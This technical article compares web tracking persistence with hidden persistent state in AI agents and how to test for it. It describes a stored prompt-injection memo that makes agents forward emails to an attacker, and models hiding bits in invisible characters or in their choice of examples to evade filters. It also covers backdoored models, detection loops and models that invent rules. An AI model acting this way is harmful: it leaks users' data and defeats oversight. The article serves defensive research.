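Partitioning controls who can read stored state but does not remove it. A tracker can still recognise a visitor who returns to the same site, and an agent can still read whatever it saved for the same project. Removing that information requires deleting the state or rewriting it to leave the information out.

### Deleting by hand

Browsers let users delete cookies early on, but Bujlow and colleagues note that each new kind of storage was most dangerous at first, because browsers added ways to clear it only later. Their 2015 survey lists many places besides cookies where a tracker could keep or recover an identifier, including databases, plug-in storage, cached files, and the browser's records of past redirects, logins and encrypted connections. A user who chooses "clear browsing data" relies on the browser maker to have included them all.

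A website's operator can also delete the site's own data from a visitor's browser by adding a Clear-Site-Data header to a response. The header lists what to delete, such as cookies, cached files and other storage. A bank could send it when a customer logs out on a shared computer. However, a tracking company can leave the header out, and no site can use it to delete another company's data.

### Private browsing

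Private browsing automates the deletion by keeping a session's cookies, history and cached files separate and discarding them when the session ends. Its main aim is to keep later users of the same computer from seeing which sites were visited. Some browsers also try to prevent websites from linking a private visit to an ordinary one.

In *An Analysis of Private Browsing Modes in Modern Browsers* (2010), Aggarwal, Bursztein and colleagues tested how well private browsing hides a session from someone who gets access to the computer afterward. They excluded snoopers with earlier access, who could just record every keystroke. To find what Firefox left behind, they read the code that writes to the user's profile. They also ran about 200 automated tests in private mode and watched which files changed.

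Some traces were outside the browser's files. The operating system kept a list of the site names it had looked up. In another experiment, the researchers visited sites in private mode, left that mode and filled the computer's memory, which made the operating system move some of the contents to a file on disk. The file contained addresses of the visited sites, links and sometimes text from their pages. Firefox itself kept security certificates and settings for individual sites.

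Of the 40 most popular Firefox add-ons, 16 also kept state from private sessions, and only one checked whether private mode was on. Eight years later, *Veil* (2018) reported that browsers still left traces in the file system, the browser cache, the list of site names and the memory saved to disk.

Some of what remained was there on purpose. Maleki (2016), in *Private Browsing*, a set of lecture notes based largely on the 2010 study, sorts the changes made during a session by who causes them:

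| Cause of the change | Examples | After the private session |
|---|---|---|
| The website alone | Cookies, history entries, cached files | All the browsers tried to delete them |
| The website, with the user's approval | Saved passwords, certificates | Often kept |
| The user | Bookmarks, downloaded files | Often kept |
| Neither | Browser updates, lists of dangerous sites | Kept and shared with ordinary browsing |

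Aggarwal and colleagues considered the simpler method of saving a copy of the user's profile before the session and restoring it afterwards, but rejected it because it would also delete new bookmarks and settings. Maleki describes a more thorough version that runs each session in its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and destroys the machine afterwards. This gives strong protection without changing the browser, but it uses a lot of resources and makes it hard to keep a downloaded file.

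### Expiry limits and redirect trackers

Most people don't browse privately all the time, so some browsers also delete data during ordinary use. Safari has the strictest limits of the main browsers. They belong to a feature called Intelligent Tracking Prevention (ITP), whose current rules WebKit describes:

| What Safari finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cookies or other data stored by scripts on a site where the user has not clicked, tapped or typed for 7 days | Deletes them |
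| Cookies that a script creates after the user follows a link containing a tracking identifier | Limits them to 24 hours |
| Cookies from a tracker's server disguised as part of the visited site | Limits them to 7 days |
| A likely tracker that the user has not interacted with in 30 days of browser use | Deletes all its data |

Safari applies the first limit only to data that scripts store, not to cookies from the site's own server. A site that tracks visitors for an advertiser through its own server can therefore still keep a long-lived identifier. Brave has similar limits, and Vekaria and colleagues report that Chrome, Firefox and Edge have none by default for first-party cookies.

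The last row covers trackers that route clicks through their own sites. Users rarely notice these sites or click on anything there, so a lack of interaction helps identify them. Firefox and Chrome likewise delete the data of sites that the browser has visited only in redirects. But many login services also redirect the browser, and browsers differ on what counts as enough interaction to keep a site's data. Brave avoids some of the guesswork by skipping known redirect trackers and giving suspected ones temporary storage.

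Safari also rechecks cached files from likely trackers. After seven days, it requests each file again as though for the first time and compares the two copies. If a tracker had hidden an identifier in the file, the new copy would normally contain a different one, because the request doesn't include the old value. When the copies differ, Safari discards the old one. It can therefore remove an identifier without knowing which part of the file held it.

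### Why every store has to be emptied at once

A tracker can restore an identifier to every store from one surviving copy, so clearing most of the stores achieves little. Clearing all of them one at a time can also fail if the tracker's script runs in between. Suppose a tracker keeps its identifier in a cookie and in the browser cache. On Monday the user deletes the cookie and then visits a site with the tracker's script, which restores the cookie from the cache. On Tuesday the user clears the cache, and at the next visit the script refills it from the cookie. Both stores still hold the identifier, although the user has cleared each of them once.

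The user therefore has to empty both stores before the script runs again. The user should also close any open pages, since a page can hold the identifier in memory and write it back.

Expiry limits have the same weakness when they apply to only one store. In February 2019, Apple announced a seven-day limit on cookies created by scripts, but scripts could still keep identifiers in other stores. Apple extended the limit to those stores in March 2020, according to its announcement quoted in Security Boulevard's *Apple Turns the Anti-Ad Thumbscrews With Safari Cookie Blocking* (2020).

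Encryption offers a way to delete many copies in one step. If a system encrypts everything it writes to disk, destroying the key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, even ones that nobody can find. Maleki gives the example of OpenBSD, an operating system that can encrypt the memory it moves to disk and lose the keys when the computer restarts. An operator could similarly give each agent project its own key and destroy the key when the project ends. That would cover forgotten backups, but not text that the agent had already copied to another project or sent in an email. (This application to agents is an inference.)

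### When tracking protection became a store

A browser that uses a person's browsing history to decide what to block must store information about that history. Safari originally made its blocking decisions this way, and *Information Leaks via Safari's Intelligent Tracking Prevention* (Janc, Kotowicz and colleagues, 2020) showed that any website could read them. The researchers, who worked at Google, reported the problem to Apple before publishing it.

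Safari built a list of likely trackers separately for each user:

1. When a page loaded something from another domain, Safari recorded which site had done so.
2. Once about three different sites had loaded content from that domain, Safari put it on the list.
3. From then on, when other sites requested something from the domain, Safari removed the cookies and shortened the address of the referring page.

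A site could detect the third step by requesting something from a domain and checking from the response whether Safari had restricted the request. The list depended on the user's browsing history, so its contents revealed something about that history. For example, readers of Polish news sites tended to have a particular Polish domain on their lists.

Websites could also write to the list, because any group of sites could load content from a domain until Safari added it. A tracker could therefore store an identifier, one bit per domain, by getting only some of its domains listed. Trackers had already used HSTS records in this way. Every website could read this identifier, even from embedded frames that had no access to ordinary storage. Safari never removed individual domains from the list, but it erased the whole list whenever the user cleared any browsing history.

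Janc and colleagues identified the personalised list as the underlying problem. They suggested either giving all Safari users the same list, which they warned might protect less well, or applying the restrictions to every domain, which they warned might break websites.

Apple moved towards treating every domain alike. WebKit's *Preventing Tracking Prevention Tracking* announced in December 2019 that Safari would shorten the referring address in all requests to other sites and block third-party cookies on any website the user had not interacted with. Once Safari blocked all third-party cookies, a site could no longer learn from missing cookies whether a domain was on the list. Safari still classifies domains and uses the result to decide whose data to delete.

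An agent could create a similar record while trying to forget. If a user asks it to forget the accountant's rounding rule, the agent might write "the user no longer wants halves rounded up" in its memory file. The file would still contain the rule, and every later session would read it. The scaffold could instead keep a list of deleted items where the model can't see it, but someone would have to protect that list too. Deleting all memories on a general schedule, such as after 30 days, doesn't require a record of what the user wanted forgotten. These examples are inferences from the Safari case.

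### Writing, storing and reading back in an agent

An operator can intervene when an agent writes state, while the state is in storage, or when the agent reads it back. In the formal model by Xie and colleagues, the scaffold retrieves text p from the persistent state P. A filter F on the way back changes this to

p = F(Access(P))

Deletion changes P, and a check at the time of writing controls what enters it. The table classifies the main measures and lists their weaknesses in the last column. These weaknesses result from how agents store and retrieve text.

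| Point | Measures | Main advantage | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Asking the user before saving; filtering or paraphrasing text before it is saved | Unwanted text never reaches the store | Text already in storage, and whatever the check misses |
| Storage | Deleting memories; expiry dates; a fresh sandbox for each session | Nobody has to recognise which text is harmful | Copies in other stores and in the provider's logs |
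| Reading back | Filtering or paraphrasing retrieved text; removing the recall tool | It also covers text saved before the defence existed | The original, which the agent may reach another way |

A fresh sandbox is a new, isolated workspace that the scaffold destroys after the session. It is the closest equivalent to Maleki's virtual machine, and it removes temporary files and hidden folders that nobody thought to look for. But it doesn't affect a memory service, a search index or a conversation the provider stores, because those are outside the workspace.

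Deleting an entry from the agent's memory is more precise, but the user has to know which entry to delete and where else the agent has copied it. Expiry dates don't depend on the user remembering, although copying can defeat them too. Suppose memories expire after 30 days and the agent saves a rule on day 1. On day 29 it writes a summary that includes the rule. If the summary gets a new date, the rule survives until day 59, and another summary can extend it again. To prevent this, the scaffold would have to give each summary the date of its oldest source:

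date(summary) = min(date of source 1, date of source 2, …)

This resembles the way FIDES combines labels. The drawback is that a single old sentence would cause a mostly new summary to expire early.

Safari restarts its seven-day countdown whenever the user interacts with the site. An agent that applied this rule to projects would never clear state from the projects used daily, where most of it accumulates. If the agent instead deleted everything after a fixed time, it would lose instructions that still apply.

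### Filtering characters and paraphrasing

Filtering and paraphrasing are meant to remove hidden information while keeping the text. Salem and colleagues tested both on the implicit memory in their time-bomb experiment. Their filter, which they call cleaning, deletes non-printing characters. For paraphrasing, they have a language model rewrite the text.

Cleaning and paraphrasing both completely removed the state when the model had stored it in invisible characters. Cleaning deletes those characters, and paraphrasing produces new text without them. Cleaning takes little computation but can damage legitimate text, since Persian spelling and some emoji depend on invisible characters. Paraphrasing requires another model call for every text, and Salem and colleagues doubt that this would be practical for all the AI-written material that may return to a model.

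They also tried both defences on the 100 answers in which GPT-5.2 had encoded eight given bits in the content through its choice of examples.

| Feature | Correct before paraphrasing | Correct after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 100% | 97% |
| Industry of the first example | 100% | 96% |
| How the examples turn out | 98% | 95% |
| All three | 98% | 95% |

Cleaning had no effect on this encoding because there were no special characters to remove. Paraphrasing had little effect because a good paraphrase keeps the examples.

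The encoding is still hard to use. When GPT-5.2 had to work out the bits itself, it got all three features right in 18% of cases, and got the individual features right in 23%, 23% and 20%. If the errors had been independent, all three would have been right about 1% of the time (0.23 × 0.23 × 0.20), so the model apparently tended to get either the whole encoding right or most of it wrong.

For now, cleaning and paraphrasing remove the encoding that models use best through prompting alone. The 18% figure may not last, because fine-tuning made the invisible encoding more reliable even in small models and might do the same for this one. Salem and colleagues did not test this. They also expect filtering to lead to an arms race, in which attackers switch encodings as soon as defenders learn to remove one.

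### Six defences against a stored instruction

Hidden encodings are unusual, and a stored instruction in plain language can be just as hard to block. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) tested six defences against a four-session attack. In the first session, an agent searches a company's documents for compliance rules and saves them to memory. One document is a fake memo with an instruction to forward outgoing emails to an outside address. In the fourth, after two ordinary sessions, the user asks the agent to review its stored policies and draft an email about a project. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the attacker or leaks the confidential project document.

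The scaffold erased the conversation after each session, but the memory and the company's documents remained. Leong ran each of nine open models 40 times with each defence and 40 times without any. Two of the models later behaved differently on a restarted system, so the last column excludes them.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, nine models | Attacks that succeeded, seven models |
|---|---|---|
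| None | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Relevance filter on the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Attack detector on the user's request | 88.9% | 100% |
| Attack detector on retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Small language model that judges retrieved documents | 88.9% | 100% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| Removing the tool that recalls memories | 11.1% | 0% |

The two filters on the user's request could not work because the instruction came from a document. The next two defences examined the document but did not recognise the memo as an attack, partly because the detector had been trained on only 48 examples and the judge was a very small model. When Leong showed the same memo to three leading commercial models, they flagged it. The security rules prohibited the agent from sending email to addresses the user had not provided, but the seven models did so.

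Removing the recall tool worked on those seven because they could no longer read the instruction in their memory, although they could still see the names of the stored entries. But when Leong repeated the test with models on Amazon's cloud service, three bypassed the defence by searching the company's documents again and finding the original memo. Mistral Large 3 carried out the attack in 39 of 40 runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 22 and GLM-5 in 13.

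Blocking the search tool as well closed this path. In 905 runs with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1, no attack succeeded when the agent had neither tool. Leong collected these runs before fixing a bug in the memory tool, so they can't be used to reliably estimate how much each tool contributes. They are consistent with the lesson from web tracking that a defender has to deal with every copy, including the source.

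Leong also tried keeping the recall tool but filtering its results to remove forwarding instructions and any email address that wasn't in the user's latest message. On three models, this reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero. The filter was a first attempt. An attacker could evade it by disguising the address, and it didn't cover the results of document searches.

None of the six defences stopped the agent from saving the instruction. But when Leong tested 29 commercial models in October 2026, some avoided saving it on their own. Claude Opus 4.5 saved nothing in any of its ten runs. Two versions of GPT-5.6 usually saved something but never the attacker's address. Most of the others saved the address every time.

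A stored instruction can also look harmless until the user makes a different request. GPT-5.4 saved the forwarding rule in all 40 runs. It sent the attacker nothing when the user asked only for a draft, but when the user supplied the text and asked the agent to send it, the attack succeeded in 20 of 20 runs. An operator therefore has reason to delete an old instruction even after seeing the agent ignore it.

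### Clearing what the user wanted to keep

A user usually loses little by deleting a cookie. Its value means nothing to them, and the site can issue another after they log in again. In an agent system, the carrier is often the work the user asked for. If the user with the price script deletes prices.py, they remove the accountant's rule but also lose the script.

The web has a milder form of this conflict. When Apple extended its seven-day limit in 2020, a developer posting as aaaaaaabcdefg123 (2020) complained that Safari would delete material people had spent a long time creating. The developer's app stored that material in the browser instead of on a server to protect users' privacy. iTnews' *Apple cops flak for deleting local browser storage after 7 days* reports that other developers feared the end of web apps that work offline. Safari now exempts web apps that users add to the home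 screen and keeps their data separate from the browser's.

That exemption works because adding an app to the home screen shows that the user wants to keep it. Private browsing similarly deletes cookies, which the website created, and keeps downloads, which the user requested. Browsers can do this because they store the two separately. But prices.py contains both the code the user requested and the comment the model added. An operator could destroy the sandbox after each session and keep only the files the user selects, but those files would still contain any comments the model added.

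Leong did not measure how removing the recall tool affects tasks that need memory, but some models handled its absence badly. Two invented forwarding rules when they could not read the real ones. The invented rules used harmless addresses, so the test recorded no attack, but a user with a real rule would have had emails sent to the wrong place. Another model stopped without trying to send the email.

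Rewriting the work is a compromise between keeping and deleting it, and its limit follows from a short argument. Let v(w) stand for the features of a piece of work w that the user needs. An acceptable rewrite R has to preserve them:

v(R(w)) = v(w)

If the hidden state s depends only on those features, so that s = g(v(w)) for some rule g, the rewrite preserves the state as well:

g(v(R(w))) = g(v(w)) = s

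Users usually don't need invisible characters, so a filter can delete them. They often do need the examples in an answer, which is why the paraphrases left the second encoding almost intact. A defender can remove more by deciding precisely what has to stay. For example, someone who needs three figures from a long report can copy the figures and discard the text.

The user of prices.py might need only correct converted prices. A tool could then delete the comments, rename the variables and put the functions in a standard order, which would remove anything hidden in those choices. These changes would also make the script harder for a person to read. The tool would keep the rounding rule, because it affects the prices.

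## Testing for hidden state from outside

A user who deletes or rewrites stored state still has to find out whether it is gone. Trackers restored deleted cookies without announcing it, so researchers built crawlers, programs that visit thousands of sites automatically, and checked what the sites stored without needing the trackers' permission. Similar tests could check whether an agent starts a new session with information left over from the last one.

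### Comparing two clean browsers

Websites store many values that aren't used for tracking, such as a language setting. In *The Web Never Forgets*, Acar and colleagues picked out the identifiers by crawling the same sites at the same time on two machines and looking for values that stayed the same on one machine but differed between the two. The table gives an invented example.

| Stored value | Machine A, first page | Machine A, later page | Machine B | Could it identify a browser? |
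|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | en | en | en | No, both machines have it |
| Time of last click | 10:02 | 10:40 | 10:03 | No, it keeps changing |
| Visitor code | 7f3a91c2 | 7f3a91c2 | e05bd846 | Yes |

The researchers also ignored cookies that expired within a month. They discarded values that had different lengths on the two machines or were more than 33% similar.

Böttger and colleagues allowed up to 60% similarity. They compared four simultaneous crawls, two each through connections in Germany and the United States. They had first tried a public database of cookies' purposes, but it listed fewer than 1% of the first-party cookies they collected as tracking cookies.

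This comparison finds values that could identify a browser, whether or not a site uses them for that. For example, a cookie that helps a site spread visitors over several servers passed Böttger and colleagues' test because some sites kept it for more than six months. Someone still has to check what each value is for.

### Deleting one store and checking again

To find out whether Flash cookies restored ordinary ones, Acar and colleagues ran four crawls of the 10,000 most popular sites in May 2014:

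1. The first crawl collected ordinary cookies and Flash cookies.
2. The second and third crawls started with the saved Flash cookies but without the ordinary cookies.
3. The fourth crawl ran on a different machine with no saved data.

Let F₂ be the text strings in the Flash cookies from the second crawl, C₂ those in its ordinary cookies, and so on for the other crawls. In slightly simplified form, the restored identifiers are

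R = (((F₂ ∩ F₃) \ F₄) ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃) \ C₄

The symbol ∩ keeps the strings that two sets share, and \ removes the strings found in the set after it. A string counts as restored only if it was in the Flash cookies, appeared in the ordinary cookies of both the second and third crawls, and never appeared in the fourth crawl, which used an unrelated machine. Without the fourth crawl, a common setting such as "volume" could look like a restored identifier.

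The researchers found 33 Flash cookies that restored ordinary cookies on 107 sites. In a separate test of 3,000 sites, they found 14 that copied identifiers in the other direction, from ordinary cookies to Flash. Together, the two kinds of copying can restore an identifier that a user of a shared computer has deleted. Suppose Alice clears her browser and the shared Flash storage, but Bob never clears his browser. When Bob next visits a site that does both kinds of copying, it can copy the identifier from his cookies into Flash, and from there it returns to Alice's browser. The researchers confirmed this on two sites.

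They also cleared a machine's cookies, Flash storage, cache and local storage, loaded Flash files from another machine, and crawled 3,000 sites again. Identifiers from 26 domains came back, and they could not explain 18 of the returns. They suspected that the trackers' servers had recognised the machine by its traits. A deletion test can therefore show that state has returned even if no one knows where it was stored.

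No tracker that restored cookies could by itself link more than 1.4% of the crawler's browsing history from before and after the deletion. But one of them sent its restored identifier to an advertising company that was present on about 11% of the sites, and that company could then link the crawler's visits to all of those sites.

### A million sites, and what crawls miss

*Online Tracking* (Englehardt and Narayanan, 2016) extended such measurements to the million most popular sites. Its open-source crawler, OpenWPM, recorded data from network traffic, scripts running in the browser, and files on disk. It used a complete version of Firefox because simpler automated browsers lack features that trackers exploit. A simpler browser would not have revealed that some sites used audio functions for fingerprinting.

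The crawl also found over 81,000 third parties on at least two sites, but only 123 on more than 1% of sites, so oversight could have the most effect if it focused on those 123. Researchers could also repeat a crawl with a protection switched on. When Englehardt and Narayanan set Firefox to block third-party cookies, they found such cookies on only 237 sites (0.4%), and only 32 of those sites had cookies containing identifiers.

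A tracker can avoid these tests by changing its identifier at every visit and recording the changes on its server. It can also hide the identifier in a longer string that the researchers' software does not split correctly. Acar and colleagues therefore describe their counts as lower bounds. Their respawning crawls also visited only home pages, whereas the 2009 Flash survey visited about ten pages per site.

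Some sites behave differently when they detect a crawler, and some set cookies only after the visitor consents, so Böttger and colleagues hid the signs of automation and had their crawler accept all cookies. Salem and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that language models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

Crawls also can't detect what companies do with data on their servers. Acar and colleagues calculated that only two of 730 companies could see more than 40% of the crawler's browsing history using their own data alone. If each company merged its records with those of one partner that knew the same identifier, 161 could see that much. The crawl could not show whether any companies actually merged their records.

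A crawler on another network would have missed the tracking on Verizon's mobile network. From 2012, Verizon added an identifying header to its customers' unencrypted web requests after they left the phone. Nothing on the phone contained the identifier, so customers could not delete it. An advertising company, Turn, used the header to restore cookies that people had deleted.

### What the discoveries changed

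KISSmetrics had already stopped respawning when it settled the lawsuit against it for about $500,000. In March 2016, the US Federal Communications Commission fined Verizon $1.35 million and required it to get customers' consent before sharing the header's identifier with other companies.

A 2009 amendment to the EU's ePrivacy Directive required websites to get consent before storing information on a user's device or reading what was already there, unless this was strictly necessary for a service the user had requested. The rule did not depend on the technology, so it covered Flash objects and cached identifiers as well as cookies.

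The advertising industry's opt-out schemes made little difference. Acar and colleagues opted out of every company listed by two of these schemes and saw no change in the copying of identifiers from ordinary cookies to Flash. The companies doing the copying had not joined the schemes.

Publicity probably explains most of the early decline in Flash respawning on American sites. The number of popular sites caught doing it fell from six in 2009 to two in July 2010. That was before the KISSmetrics case and before browsers gained the ability to clear Flash storage in 2011. But the numbers are small, and the 2010 survey covered fewer pages on each site, so part of the drop may be due to the method.

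The lawsuits probably reinforced this decline, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the press coverage that preceded them. Englehardt and Narayanan report that respawning decreased after the publicity and settlements, particularly in the United States, but continued elsewhere. Of the ten popular sites where Acar and colleagues found respawning in 2014, nine belonged to Chinese companies, one of them in Hong Kong, and the tenth was the Russian search engine Yandex. American newspapers and courts had less influence over these companies.

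Changes to browsers ended Flash respawning in most of the world. Adobe stopped supporting Flash outside mainland China at the end of 2020, and the main browser makers removed it, so trackers could no longer use its storage in those browsers. This fits the view of Vekaria and colleagues that regulation has changed tracking more gradually than browsers have. A separate edition of Flash remained available in mainland China, so trackers there may still have been able to use its storage. Trackers also had other methods of respawning, and in 2021 they were still restoring cookies from network addresses and other traits.

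### Comparing an agent's storage before and after

A tester can adapt the two-browser comparison to agents by starting with two identical copies of an agent system. The user makes the same request in both but mentions the accountant's rounding rule in only one. After both sessions end, the tester compares every place where data can outlast a session, including the workspace, memory files, search indexes, tool lists and anything the provider stores.

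A language model's answers vary, so two sessions with the same request may leave different comments and variable names. Comparing a single pair would therefore produce many meaningless differences. The tester could run each version 20 times and look for content that appears in most of the sessions that mentioned the rule and in few or none of the others. Searching for the exact wording would miss a paraphrase, much as the web researchers missed identifiers inside longer strings.

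This design is an inference from the web studies. Xu and colleagues carried out part of it by checking an agent's memory file and scheduled tasks for planted instructions, but they did not compare all of the agent's storage.

### Deleting one carrier from an agent

The web researchers' deletion test needs more controls in an agent system, because a model can reconstruct deleted content from what remains. Suppose the accountant's rule is in the agent's memory file, in a comment in prices.py and in the code itself. The tester deletes the memory entry from several copies of the project and varies what else remains. After several sessions, the tester checks how often the rule has returned to the memory file.

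| What the tester leaves in place | What could bring the rule back |
|---|---|
| The comment and the code | Either of them, or a copy the tester does not know about |
| The code only | The code, or an unknown copy |
| Neither, with the code rewritten to round differently | An unknown copy, or a guess by the model |
| A new project in which nobody ever mentioned the rule | A guess by the model |

The drop in the return rate from one row to the next estimates what each carrier contributes. If the rule returns more often in the third row than in the fourth, the tester has probably missed a copy. The new project has the same purpose as the unrelated machine in the 2014 study.

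None of the experiments described so far used this whole design, but Leong's work on stored instructions came close. After Leong removed the tool for recalling memories, some agents found the same instruction again in its source document.

### Replacing the text that comes back

Salem and colleagues propose a test for state hidden in the text itself. The tester replaces a model's earlier output with another model's version and checks whether the first model then behaves differently. They also suggest repeating tests once a model is in use, because tests before release may not be able to trigger a backdoor that builds up over many conversations.

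| Test on an agent or model | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| Compare all storage before and after a session | Xu and colleagues checked two kinds of storage |
| Delete one carrier and watch for its return | Leong blocked one carrier, and some agents used another |
| Replace returned text with another model's version | Salem and colleagues proposed it but did not run it |
| Repeat the tests after release | Salem and colleagues proposed it but did not run it |
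| Search many outputs for statistical signs of a code | Salem and colleagues proposed it but did not run it |
| Filter or paraphrase the returned text | Salem and colleagues ran it |

The replacement test works best when each original is compared with its replacement. Suppose a tester suspects that an assistant's saved reports make later sessions recommend a particular supplier. The tester collects 200 reports and has a different model rewrite each one, keeping the facts the same. The tester then gives the assistant each original and each rewrite in a separate fresh session and asks the same question about which supplier to use. The results below are invented.

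| | New version: supplier recommended | New version: not recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Original: supplier recommended | 20 | 24 |
| Original: not recommended | 6 | 150 |

The assistant recommended the supplier for 44 of the originals (22%) and 26 of the new versions (13%). In 170 pairs, both versions led to the same result, so the test depends on the other 30. If the choice of version made no difference, the original would be the one that led to the recommendation in about half of these 30 pairs. Instead, it was in 24. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is

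p = 2 × P(X ≥ 24) ≈ 0.0014

where X is the number of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin. The estimated difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 14.

About 140 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. If the true difference were 3 points and the results still differed in 15% of pairs, the tester would need about 1,300 pairs for the same chance.

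A clear difference does not prove that the reports contain a code. The other model may have written less persuasively, or the assistant may prefer its own style. To check, the tester could add reports that the assistant wrote from the same facts in a session with no history. If those reports also led to 44 recommendations, the assistant's style would be the more likely cause.

Finding no difference does not prove that the reports are clean either. A replacement that keeps all the content also keeps any state encoded in the choice of content. If a saved report records only five of the time bomb's eight conditions, the original and the replacement will probably lead to the same answer. To detect the time bomb, the tester would need reports from a long enough series of conversations, or some way to read the state directly.

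### Feeding a model its own output

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, August 2026) tested whether reingestion can expose a planted behaviour. Hasan and Hossain fine-tuned six open models to produce an attack label, such as "data exfiltration", in response to certain kinds of request. They gave each model 20 ordinary starting prompts, such as a request for a joke, and sent each answer back as the next input, without the rest of the conversation, for up to ten steps. For comparison, they also sent each starting prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

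The loop exposed the backdoor in five of the six models. With each prompt on each model counted as one test, the loop succeeded in 23 of 120 tests (19.2%), while repeating the prompt succeeded in only one. The loop also raised two false alarms on the original models, which had no backdoor, so 23 of its 25 alarms were correct (92.0%). In both false alarms, the model's output mentioned surveillance in a harmless context.

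If every prompt had an independent 19.2% chance of exposing a backdoor, ten prompts would find it with probability

1 − (1 − 0.192)¹⁰ ≈ 0.88

But the models differed too much for a single rate to describe them. The last column below applies the same formula to each model's own rate.

| Model | Prompts that exposed the backdoor | Estimated chance with ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 of 20 | 99.9% |
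| Mistral | 7 of 20 | 98.7% |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 of 20 | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 of 20 | 40.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 20 | 40.1% |
| Gemma-3 | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The last column averages 61%, well below 88%. Gemma-3 shows why the independence assumption fails. If its true rate had been 19.2%, the chance of all 20 prompts failing would have been only about 1.4%. More likely, something about the model made every prompt likely to fail, so trying another prompt added little. Twenty failures are compatible with any rate from zero to about 14%. If the rate is zero, no number of prompts will expose the backdoor.

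Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections, avoided both false alarms and used 60% fewer queries. They chose this limit after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new models.

The fine-tuning data probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. The loop puts the model's answer where a user's request would normally go, which leads the model to write something like a user's request. Because 80% of users' requests in the fine-tuning data were triggers for the backdoor, the models tended to write a trigger and then respond to it at the next step. In one conversation that began with a question about Python, Mistral asked for database credentials at step 8 and produced the attack label at step 9.

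Hasan and Hossain did not test the loop at realistic poisoning levels, which are about 1 to 3% of the training data. The loop also worked only because they knew which labels to look for. It might miss a time bomb, since the model would have to write about all eight signs of financial trouble by itself and carry the state correctly from step to step, though this is an inference because none of their backdoors accumulated state.

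### Why one logging result is weak evidence

Better logs should make hidden state easier to find, and Wang reports an apparently large effect in a comparison covering 4,000 runs. Standard logs of tool calls, inputs, outputs and errors captured 25% of the relevant state. Logs that also recorded event triggers, transfers between agents and changes to the list of tools captured 75%.

However, Wang fixed in advance which events each kind of log could record. If one log records one of four equally common kinds of relevant event and the other records three, they will capture 25% and 75% of those events however many times the experiment runs. The 4,000 runs therefore add almost nothing to what the design determined. Wang acknowledges this and reports the gap without a significance test.

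The result does illustrate that a log can't show events it doesn't record. Wang also infers from the 25% figure that standard logs would miss a malicious plug-in in AutoGPT, an open-source agent system, but did not run that attack. In a stronger experiment, one team would hide state in an agent system, and a second team that did not know the method would try to find it with each kind of log. The number of cases the second team solved would then depend on how useful the logs were.

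### Who can run these tests

Anyone can run all of these tests on an open model with an open scaffold, because they can inspect every file and change any text before the model receives it. A customer of a closed service can access only part of the system. The table is an inference from how such services work.

| Test | Customer of a closed service | Auditor with access to the provider's systems |
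|---|---|---|
| Compare all storage | Only the customer's own files and whatever the service lists | Also caches, logs and internal databases |
| Delete one carrier | Only where the service offers deletion, without confirmation that every copy is gone | Any carrier, with confirmation |
| Replace returned text | Only readable text | Also encrypted items, if the provider supplies the keys |
| Feed output back | Yes | Yes |

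Customers can learn something about a closed system without seeing inside it. Gu and colleagues, for example, detected shared prompt caches by measuring response times. But encrypted reasoning items are harder to test because a customer can't read them or write a valid replacement. A customer can only leave one out, where the service allows it, and see whether the next answer changes. If it does, the item affected the answer, but the customer still doesn't know whether the item contained ordinary reasoning or undeclared state.

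Web researchers could publish their findings about a tracker without asking its operator for access, which made publicity an effective form of pressure. If an agent's scaffold is closed, the company under audit controls much of the evidence. It could give the auditor a test account that returns readable reasoning, and permission to publish the results. The auditor would also need a way to confirm that the test account runs the same software as customers' accounts.
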